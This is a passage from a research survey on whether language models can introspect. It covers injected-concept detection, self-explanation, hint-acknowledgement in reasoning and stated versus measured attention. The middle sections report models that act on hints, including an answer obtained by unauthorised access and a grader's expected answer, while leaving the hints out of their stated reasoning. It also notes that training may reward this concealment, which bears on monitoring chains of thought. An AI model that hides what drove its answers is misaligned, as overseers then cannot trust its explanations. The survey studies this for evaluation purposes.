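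That information could be stored self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to choose in a certain way may also dispose it to describe itself correctly, as with the model that learned to call itself risk-seeking. The model states how much weight it gives each feature without writing out a choice, so there may be no decision under way for it to monitor. Training it to report might then teach it only to express a stored preference as a number. An experimenter could test this by altering the network's activations so that ceiling height temporarily counts for more. The model's report would change if it were based on monitoring, but not if it were a stored description.

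The last two rows cover new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, where the models relied on their own ideas of what the character would like. An outsider could guess many of these preferences too. To show that the models improved because they had better access to their own processing, researchers would need to give another model the same training and see whether it predicted the weights equally well. The training carried over to new characters and to preferences the researchers had not taught, but every test involved weighing attributes in a choice.

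### Explaining activations and predicting interventions

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained one model, the explainer, to answer questions about another, the target, using answers that researchers had obtained by examining or altering the target. In the self-explanation condition, the explainer started as a copy of the target. Only the explainer changed during training, so it learned to describe its original state. Li and colleagues accept that this isn't strictly self-explanation, but the setup avoids the problem seen in small networks that changed themselves while learning to predict their own activations.

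The explainers learned three tasks:

- Given a vector from the target, say what kind of text activates it, for example "city names". The researchers inserted the vector among the explainer's input embeddings, as if it were a word.
- Predict what happens to the target's answer when an experimenter replaces some of its activations on "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of".
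- Predict what happens to the target's answer to a multiple-choice question when an experimenter removes a hint such as "Hint: B".

For the first task, the researchers trained explainers on individual features of Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on new features and on whole activation vectors, which the training had not included. The table gives two scores out of 100. The first measures how closely the descriptions matched reference descriptions, and the second measures how well they predicted where in a text the vector would be active.

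| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, best version | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals, but Llama 3 8B, an earlier relative of the target model, explained the target about as well as the target's own copy did. Having activations similar to the target's seems to help, as Li and colleagues also suggest, and a different model can have those. Song and colleagues raised the same difficulty about self-prediction when they compared models with others very similar to them.

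Self-explanation also needed less training data. With under 1% of the training features, Llama's copy reached 71% of its final score on new features, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score. This makes sense if the copy already has the information in a usable form and mainly has to learn how to express it.

The advantage was larger when explainers predicted the effects of interventions. When predicting the effect of replacing its own activations, Qwen3 8B was completely correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same task and 5.0% for Qwen without the training. For predicting the effect of removing a hint, the figures were 83.4%, 58.1% and 8.9%. Before training, Qwen predicted a changed answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that removing the hint changed the answer in about half.

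Simulation could explain much of this. To predict what the target would answer without the hint, a copy of it can ignore the hint and work out its own answer, which will usually match the target's. A closely related model might do almost as well, but the outside model used for these tasks came from a different family.

None of the tasks required the explainer to monitor its own work. In the first task, it received the vector as input, much as a person might read their own brain scan. A model reporting on a translation it has just finished would have to find the relevant activations itself.

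### Learning to detect an injection

Injection training requires a model to report a change to its own activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. They added each concept vector only at the prompt's last token, about two thirds of the way through the network. The training also included trials without an injection, trials where the prompt suggested the wrong concept, and random vectors, which the models learned to reject.

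| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Correct concept named after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the models gave a false alarm in the main test, and all outperformed Opus 4.1, which Lindsey had tested without such training.

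Rivera and Africa expected injections to be detectable because a simple calculation would be enough. If activations vary randomly around a usual value *μ*, the best detector for a known vector *v* computes

*s = v · Σ⁻¹(h − μ)*

and answers yes when *s* exceeds a threshold. The term *Σ⁻¹* reduces the weight of directions in which the activation *h* varies a lot anyway. Such a detector should improve sharply as the injection gets stronger, and Gemma's detection rate rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

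The detector should also miss vectors that point in unfamiliar directions. Rivera and Africa tested this by deriving vectors in different ways and giving them all the same length. A vector's cosine with the usual concept vector is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Source of the vector | Cosine with the usual vector | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Same method as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
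| Logistic regression probe | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression probe | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The model had therefore not learned to detect alterations in general, so a "no" meant only that it had detected nothing resembling the vectors it was trained on.

In Gemma, the disturbances caused by different concepts gradually turned towards a common direction in later layers. When the researchers predicted the final disturbance and added it to the last layer, the probability of "detected" was about 50%, the same as after a normal injection. Adding the original concept vector there gave only 33%. The untrained network transformed disturbances in a similar way, but this did not lead to a report, so training apparently connected an existing process to the answer. Other evidence suggests that training may bring out an existing ability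 more than create a new one. Lederman and Mahowald found a suppressed "yes" in untrained models, and Macar and colleagues raised detection in Gemma 3 by training only a small addition to the network.

Rivera and Africa also tested whether models that could detect an injection could resist one. They injected vectors that favored a wrong answer to a factual question. All five models tested gave the wrong answer more often after detection training, and Gemma's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This was partly because strong injections made the original models produce garbled text, which didn't count as the wrong answer. Still, the ability to report an injection gave no protection against it, whereas an attention schema should help to correct a disturbance. However, the training had never rewarded resistance.

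The training damaged other abilities too. Gemma's score on school-level math problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests even without an injection, up from 1%.

### Does practice in reporting improve control?

In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman applied attention schema theory to this kind of training. They reasoned that if a model detects injections using a model of its own processing, it should also be able to use that self-model for other purposes, especially control. They trained Gemma 3 27B to report injections, then tested whether it had become better at controlling its activations or at answering other questions about an injected concept.

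They trained one version only to detect injections and another to detect them and name the concept. The 300 training concepts did not overlap with the 50 test concepts. Several features of the design removed weaknesses in Lindsey's procedure:

- They added the vector at its original strength, in layer 42 of 62, and only while the network processed the prompt. It could not directly push the model towards a word while it was answering.
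- They asked about detection and naming separately. In a pilot, an untrained model claimed fewer detections when they asked for a single yes or no, as one would expect if it sometimes said yes to start talking about the concept.
- They varied the answers, so that a model might have to say "east" for an injection and "west" for none. A general push towards "yes" would not help with these.
- They recalculated the concept vectors every 50 training steps, because training could change how the network represented each concept.

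Without training, the model did worse than guessing. It reported an injection on 37.2% of injection trials and 75.4% of control trials. Both trained versions detected every injection and gave no false alarms. The version trained to name concepts was right on 84.6% of injection trials, and some of its errors were close, such as "perspicuity" for "perception". The ability carried over to new concepts, but the test used the same prompts as the training, so it didn't measure whether the ability carries over to new ways of asking.

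Training the model only to detect injected concepts barely improved its ability to name them. The trained model named 2.6% of them, compared with 0% for the original model. This supports the earlier evidence that detection and naming depend on largely different processes.

To test control, Thompson and colleagues adapted Lindsey's task of copying a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about a concept. They measured

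*D = average over tokens of [cos(pᵢ, v) − cos(nᵢ, v)],*

where *v* is the concept's vector, and *pᵢ* and *nᵢ* are the activations at token *i* when the model is told to think about the concept and not to. A larger *D* means that the instruction made more difference to how strongly the concept was present. Training on detection raised *D* slightly (*p* = 0.12), and training on naming lowered it slightly (*p* = 0.06). Neither change was statistically significant. With 50 concepts, the experiment could have missed a small gain, but there is no sign of a large one.

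This is evidence against the idea that training built a new attention schema or improved an old one. It is weaker evidence about whether the reports draw on a schema. If Gemma already had one, training might have taught it to report the schema's contents without changing the schema, and its control over its activations would have stayed the same. Researchers could test this by altering the internal signal behind the report and checking whether the model's control changes too.

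In the last test, the researchers injected a concept, told the model not to name it, and asked whether it was living, where one might find it and what its opposite was. The original model and the version trained on detection both answered "living" for all six concepts, including concrete and spears. The version trained on naming answered "living" for five of them and "Popes" for popes. For tulips, it gave the location as "the tulip festival!", and for champions, it gave the opposite as "champions". It seems to have learned to say the word that goes with a vector without being able to use the concept freely.

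The test used only six concepts for each question, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. The researchers saw no sign that the trained versions did better and did not run a larger study. The injection method might also have caused the failure. Claude could reason with an inserted concept, such as "ant" in the question about legs. A vector added in layer 42 of Gemma leaves 20 layers to work out a property, and an earlier injection might have given better answers.

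Thompson and colleagues conclude that detecting and naming injections may have little to do with self-modelling. They suggest training models to control their activations, then testing whether the models get better at detecting injections. They argue that in humans, the need to control attention probably led to introspection.

### Claims that depend on training and prompting

Training can also change what a model says about itself without improving its access to its internal states, because the reward need not depend on those states. For example, developers can reward a model for denying that it has experiences, and Perez and Long point out that users of a romantic chatbot might reward it for claiming emotions.

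Claims about experience differ greatly between models and prompts. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) asked seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models what, if anything, "the direct subjective experience" was. In 50 trials with no preparation, Claude 4 Opus always claimed an experience and the other six models never did. When first told to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding their output back into their input, the models claimed an experience on 66% to 100% of trials. Writing about Roman history or generating ideas about consciousness did not have this effect on those six.

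The prompt also told the models to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations", which may have discouraged their usual disclaimers. The models did respond differently to the different prompts, but this does not show that they were reporting a new internal state.

Berg and colleagues changed the strength of features associated with deception and role-play inside Llama 3.3 70B, gave it the same prompt about focus, and asked whether it was conscious. It said yes on 96% of trials when they suppressed these features and on 16% when they strengthened them. If the model were role-playing when it claimed to be conscious, one might expect the opposite. The model also answered questions about common misconceptions more accurately when they suppressed the features (44%) than when they strengthened them (20%). Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role when it denies having experiences.

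They also acknowledge that a model may imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that models do this. Features for deception would then stay inactive during a false claim of experience, because the network does not represent the claim as a performance. Imitation alone does not explain why suppressing these features produces more such claims. But if developers have trained the model to deny experience, and its denials depend partly on these features, suppressing them could weaken the denials and allow the model to imitate human descriptions.

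Berg and colleagues offer two reasons to doubt that suppression merely undoes training. Suppression produced no claims of experience after the control prompts, and it had little effect on other kinds of text that training discourages, such as violent content. However, denials of experience could depend on different features from refusals to write about violence, and Berg and colleagues accept that settling this would require comparing models with different post-training. The experiment shows what makes a model produce these claims, but it does not show whether they are accurate.

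### Telling better access from a new habit

When a state can be checked, researchers can test whether training has improved a model's access to it or only changed what the model tends to say:

| Test after training | Better access predicts | A new habit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Compare injection and control trials | hits rise more than false alarms, so *d′* rises | both rise, and *d′* stays much the same |
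| Make a closely matched false claim | the model rejects it | the model accepts it too |
| Train another copy on shuffled answers | that copy gains little | that copy changes in a similar way |
| Alter the state without further training | the report follows the state | the report stays the same |
| Ask about the state in an unfamiliar way | the model still answers correctly | accuracy falls |

A hit rate can be misleading without the false-alarm rate. Suppose training raises a model's hit rate from 20% to 60% and its false-alarm rate from 1% to 20%. The model detects three times as many injections, but its *d′* falls from about 1.5 to 1.1. A greater tendency to report injections can't explain Thompson and colleagues' results, since hits rose to 100% while false alarms fell to zero. Their version of Gemma also answered most unrelated yes-or-no questions correctly under injection. A stricter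 check would use Lederman and Mahowald's closely matched questions, such as the one about having hands.

Even a model that passed all these tests might be simulating its answers, so researchers would still need to compare it with a nearly identical model that had the same training.

These tests are much harder to apply to claims of experience, because nobody has trials where the right answer is known to be no. Perez and Long suggest checking whether such claims are consistent across wordings and across slightly different versions of a model. They also suggest giving the model evidence against its claim, reasoning that a person in pain does not stop believing they are in pain after reading an argument. But a model firmly trained to claim or deny experience could be just as consistent and just as hard to persuade.

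## Asking models which inputs they attended to or used

A model's statement about what drove its answer is easier to check than a claim about experience, because an experimenter can remove the supposed cause and run the model again. Such statements are also the closest most research has come to studying reports like "I focused on the word 'bank'".

### The perturbation test

The basic test has five steps:

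1. Give the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask what in the prompt led to that answer, and record the stated cause.
3. Remove or change the stated cause, leave the rest of the prompt alone, and run the model in a fresh conversation.
4. See whether the answer changes.
5. Repeat this with parts of the prompt that the model did not name, and rerun the original prompt to learn how often the answer changes anyway.

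In an example from Chua and Evans (2025), *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, a model was asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. It correctly chose the Mississippian. When the prompt also said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was Hohokam, the model switched to Hohokam. In one response, it wrote that the Hohokam were known for building mounds and growing maize and squash. In another, it wrote that Mississippian seemed to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice.

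The model answers Mississippian when the professor is removed from the prompt, so its second explanation cites a real cause. An experimenter could test the first explanation by removing the maize and squash but keeping the professor. If the model still answered Hohokam, the crops it cited had made no difference.

The deletion test can miss a real cause when another input is enough to produce the same answer. If the prompt also contained an answer key marked "Hohokam", deleting the mention of the professor might not change the answer, because the key alone would be enough. The experimenter would have to delete each one separately and then both together.

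### Hints that models use but do not mention

Most studies add a cue to the prompt, confirm that it changes the answer, and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models prompts containing a bias, such as a suggested answer, and found that the bias changed the answers without appearing in the models' written reasoning. Chua and Evans note that these were older models such as GPT-3.5.

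Newer "reasoning models" are trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Chua and Evans compared three of them with seven ordinary models. They looked only at cases where a cue had changed the answer, and had another model judge whether the response described the cue's influence rather than just repeating the cue.

| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
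|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for the option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

These percentages penalise only omissions, so a model that cited the professor as an influence on every answer would score 100%. Chua and Evans therefore also calculated a score that penalises false mentions, and the reasoning models still did better.

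They suspect that ordinary models learn to leave cues out because their training rewards responses that look convincing. When they had GPT-4o grade pairs of responses, it strongly favored those that did not mention the cue. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for the systems that developers use to assign rewards.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they also found that when reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, it still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

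Young tested 12 open reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint and found an overall rate of 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. But the rates depend heavily on the scoring method. For the first column of results, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the second, a keyword search scored the responses, and three other models voted on those it did not settle.

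| Hint | Judged by Claude | Keywords, then a vote |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in a previous conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counts a response that merely repeats "the professor believes", which probably explains much of the gap in the second row. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double Chen and colleagues' figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A single percentage is therefore weak evidence of how honest or self-aware a model is.

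Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever its subject.

### Mentioning a cause and reporting it afterwards

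A reasoning model that writes "I should respect the professor's choice" may then choose Hohokam because it wrote that sentence. In that case, the sentence is part of how the model reaches its answer, and later layers can read it like any other text. The written reasoning is therefore useful to anyone monitoring the model, even if the model has no access to its hidden processing.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested whether models report the influence of an expert's opinion on their answers. Adding a sentence to the prompt that attributed a wrong option to a domain expert raised the rate at which three small models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested gave the expert's opinion as a reason in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The models had at most a few billion parameters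 or were otherwise not the strongest available, so these rates may not hold for larger ones. The expert's opinion was also still in the prompt when the models explained their choices, so they could have inferred its influence without any access to their own processing.

Eftekharizadeh points out that when an explanation omits a cause, this does not show that the network ignored it while explaining. Information about the expert could shape the explanation without appearing in it. A correct mention does not show access either, because an outsider who reads the prompt can also guess that an expert's opinion matters.

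*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model predicts another's behavior with the help of an explanation for one of its answers. Either the model that gave the answer or a model from a different family wrote the explanation. In all five families tested, the model's own explanations led to better predictions, so they evidently contain information that the other model's explanations lack. That information could be about the causes of the answer, but it could also be about what the model believes or how it reads the question. As with self-prediction, a closely related model might have explained the answer just as well.

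### Asking about single words and whole images

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, ran the perturbation test on single words. They deleted one word from a model's reasoning and checked whether the model's most likely next word changed. If it did, they asked the model whether the deletion would change the next word. In one case, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, and "significant" became the most likely next word at 12.1%. The model said the deletion would make no difference.

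Across three sets of questions, two Qwen models denied the influence of 31% to 80% of such words, and two Gemma models denied 11% to 46%. Many of these denials concern close contests between two words, as in the example, and a person would hardly expect "and" to decide one. Jiang and colleagues calculated the rates only for words that did have an effect, so a model that always said "no" would score 100%. The rates therefore don't show how well the models told influential words from others.

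The models' answers largely agreed with those of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 and human annotators. This suggests that they were judging which words ought to matter, as any reader could. Such judgments can still be useful. When Jiang and colleagues suppressed the most influential word in each prompt, the smallest model's accuracy on school-level math problems fell from 72.3% to 44.2%, because that word was often a number the model needed. When they suppressed the most influential word that the model had called irrelevant, accuracy rose to 81.2%. The model was a good judge of what the problem required and a poor witness to what had influenced it. (The instructions for this experiment did tell the model that function words are almost always filler.)

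In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) used larger pieces of input. They gave ten models a text and an image and asked what answer each input would have supported on its own. They then removed either the text or the image and ran the models again. The table shows how often the models' statements implied that one input was enough, and how often it actually was.

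| Task and claim | Stated | Found by removal |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres: the plot summary alone gives the same answer | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Film genres: neither input alone does | 14.3% | 38.0% |
| Is a function odd or even: either input alone does | 92.6% | 80.9% |
| Maximum flow through a graph: either input alone does | 88.3% | 54.6% |

In the last two tasks, the text and the image contain the same information, so the models' statements were reasonable descriptions of the problem. But they were wrong about the models themselves, which often answered differently when given only the text or only the image. The percentages are calculated over all the questions, so even a close match would not have shown that the models' statements were right for each question.

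Javadov and colleagues also withheld one input and asked the models to predict the answer they would give with it. On the film task, restoring the input changed the answer in a median of 70.1% of cases, but the models rarely predicted a change. Part of this gap is unavoidable. If there is a 30% chance that a model will keep its current answer and a smaller chance of each alternative, the current answer is the best single guess, even though it will probably change. The models' direct statements about whether they had enough information are fairer evidence, but there too the models missed many cases where the answer changed.

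Researchers can also ask a model to edit the input so that its own answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were consistently better at this. But changing "excellent" to "terrible" will reverse almost any model's classification of a film review, so the larger models may just know the task better. It would be useful to test whether a model's edits reverse its own answers more often than another model's edits do.

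### Stated attention and measured attention

None of these studies compares what a model says it attended to with its attention weights, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no published study that does so by asking an ordinary language model in plain words. Jiang and colleagues came close. They found that words whose deletion changed the prediction received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention, but they asked the models about deletions, not attention, and did not compare the answers with the weights.

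In the closest experiment, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained a small Llama model to estimate how much weight a particular attention head put on a particular word. The question was in ordinary language, but an added component gave the answer as a number between 0 and 1. After ordinary training, the estimates closely matched the real weights on new text. But when the researchers altered the weights, the estimates mostly didn't change to match, especially in later layers. The model had learned to infer the usual weight from other information.

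Training on altered weights made the estimates follow the alterations much better. However, Tang and colleagues trained a separate version of the model for each weight, so no single version could summarise where attention was going overall. In related experiments on single-neuron activations, they applied the trained changes only while the model processed the question, not the text before it, and the estimates stopped following the alterations altogether. They conclude that the original network does not make these values available for report and that training has to change the processing where the values arise. This would be unsurprising for attention weights, since an attention head outputs the information it retrieved, not the weights.

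A model's statement about its attention can also be true because outside software enforces it. Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, divided long documents into numbered segments and had models announce which segment they would use next. Software then blocked most of the models' attention to the other segments. This blocking made the announcements accurate, so their accuracy is not evidence of self-knowledge.

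The same setup could provide the missing comparison. The models make the same kind of announcement when the software blocks nothing, so researchers could measure whether attention still goes mostly to the announced segment. Turning on the blocking lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, which may mean the models had been using segments they did not announce, although the blocking itself may also have disrupted them.

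### Separating attention from a model of attention

Even a perfect match between stated and measured attention would not show how the model produced the statement. Normandale and colleagues propose a test that addresses this by altering a candidate self-model and looking for changes in both priorities and reports. They present it as a test for consciousness, but it would directly test whether one internal variable guides both attention and speech.

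They take their target from a list of indicators in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by Butlin, Long, Elmoznino and others. Each indicator is a property that is important in some theory of consciousness and that researchers can look for in an AI system. The indicator from attention schema theory is "a predictive model representing and enabling control over the current state of attention". One from global workspace theory is attention that depends on the system's current state. Neither indicator covers reports, so a network could have both and still be guessing when it describes its attention.

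Altering the self-model alone cannot settle where a report comes from. If attention follows the self-model, both will point to the new word, and the report could be based on either. The experimenter needs to move each one while holding the other still. With the sentence about the bank and the river, this could work as follows:

1. Run the translation undisturbed. Record the attention weights and the candidate self-model, both of which favor "bank".
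2. Run it again and force the chosen heads towards "river". Wherever the candidate appears, overwrite it with its recorded value, so that it still indicates "bank".
3. In another run, set the candidate to "river" and copy the recorded attention weights back into the heads, so that they still favor "bank".
4. In a final run, set the candidate to "river" and leave attention free.
5. Supply the same French translation every time, stop all interventions, and ask which word the model focused on.

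The overwriting in the second step is essential because a working self-model would normally detect that attention had moved and update itself. The model would then report "river" whether or not its report relied on a self-model. Supplying the translation keeps the model from inferring the answer from differences in its own text.

Tang and colleagues' method for altering a weight would work for the second step. To raise one word's weight from *α* to *τ*, they multiply all the others by *(1 − τ) / (1 − α)*, so that the total stays at 1. If a head gives 67% of its attention to "bank", 24% to "river" and 9% to "walked", raising "river" to 60% lowers "bank" to 35% and "walked" to 5%.

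The table below is a derivation from the definitions of the four routes. Nobody has run this experiment.

| Source of the report | Attention moved to "river", self-model held | Self-model moved to "river", attention held | Self-model moved to "river", attention free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout of what attention fetched | "river" | "bank" | whichever word attention ends up on |
| Self-model | "bank" | "river" | "river", and attention moves there too |
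| Inference from the text | "bank" | "bank" | "bank" |
| Learned talk | the usual answer | the usual answer | the usual answer |

The first two columns distinguish a readout from a self-model, because a readout would give a true report in both and a self-model would give a false one in both. The last column tests whether the variable controls attention. If the report changed to "river" but attention stayed on "bank", the variable would affect speech but not attention, and so would not be an attention schema. Inference and learned talk predict the same result as each other in every column. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the sentence to make a different word hard to translate.

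A real network might give a mixed result, so measuring the shift in the probabilities of "river" and "bank" would be better than counting answers. To rule out causal bypassing, the experimenter should also ask the model to name any word from the sentence, and check that the interventions don't raise the probability of "river" as much as they do for the original question.

### What stands in the way

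Nobody has identified an attention schema in a language model, so there is no agreed variable to alter. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Tran, 2026) describes a similar search for a different self-related property. Tran found an internal mark that distinguishes a model's own messages in 13 of 25 open models and, after editing the network, concluded that a model recognises its own messages by reading out this mark. That search was easier because there is a fact about which messages a model wrote, but no comparable fact about which word a network focused on when over a thousand sets of attention weights disagree.

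The experimenter therefore has to define focus before looking for a model of it. One could weight the attention heads by their effect on the output, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did, or define focus as the word whose removal changes the translation most. These definitions could pick out different words, so a report that looks false under one might be true under the other.

If researchers try enough candidate variables, one will also seem to work by chance. Eftekharizadeh guarded against this by using one set of questions to choose the variable, where to alter it and what would count as success, then testing those choices once on other questions. The study shows why such care is needed. In one model, a direction in the activations almost perfectly identified which option the expert had named, and altering it changed the explanation more than altering a random direction of similar geometry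 did. But when Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction in the same way to scrambled labels, altering that direction produced 61–76% of the effect, so most of the effect had nothing to do with what the original direction was supposed to represent.

For an attention schema, the experimenter could run the equivalent control by fitting a second candidate after shuffling the record of which word the network had attended to. The experimenter would also have to check that both candidates changed the activations by similar amounts. In Eftekharizadeh's study, the one result that passed its main control is hard to interpret because the real and control edits differed in size.

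It is also difficult to change attention while holding the self-model fixed. Forcing heads towards "river" changes the information they retrieve, which alters every later layer, including layers that might contain other copies of the self-model. Restoring a copy to its old value combines it with activations that would not normally occur alongside it. Networks can also compensate for damage to one component through others, as Tang and colleagues note, so changing a component may have only a small effect even when the network depends on it. A shift in attention may also be too weak to matter, as it often was in Dangal and Shakya's experiments. Before interpreting an unchanged report, researchers would need to confirm that the intervention had changed how the network processed the sentence.

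Failing to find the predicted pattern would count only against the candidate self-model that researchers tested. The network might have a self-model elsewhere, spread over many directions or in a form that a simple edit cannot change. Finding the pattern of false reports in the table would be much more informative, because ordinary disruption gives no reason to expect the model to name "bank" when it attends to "river" and vice versa.
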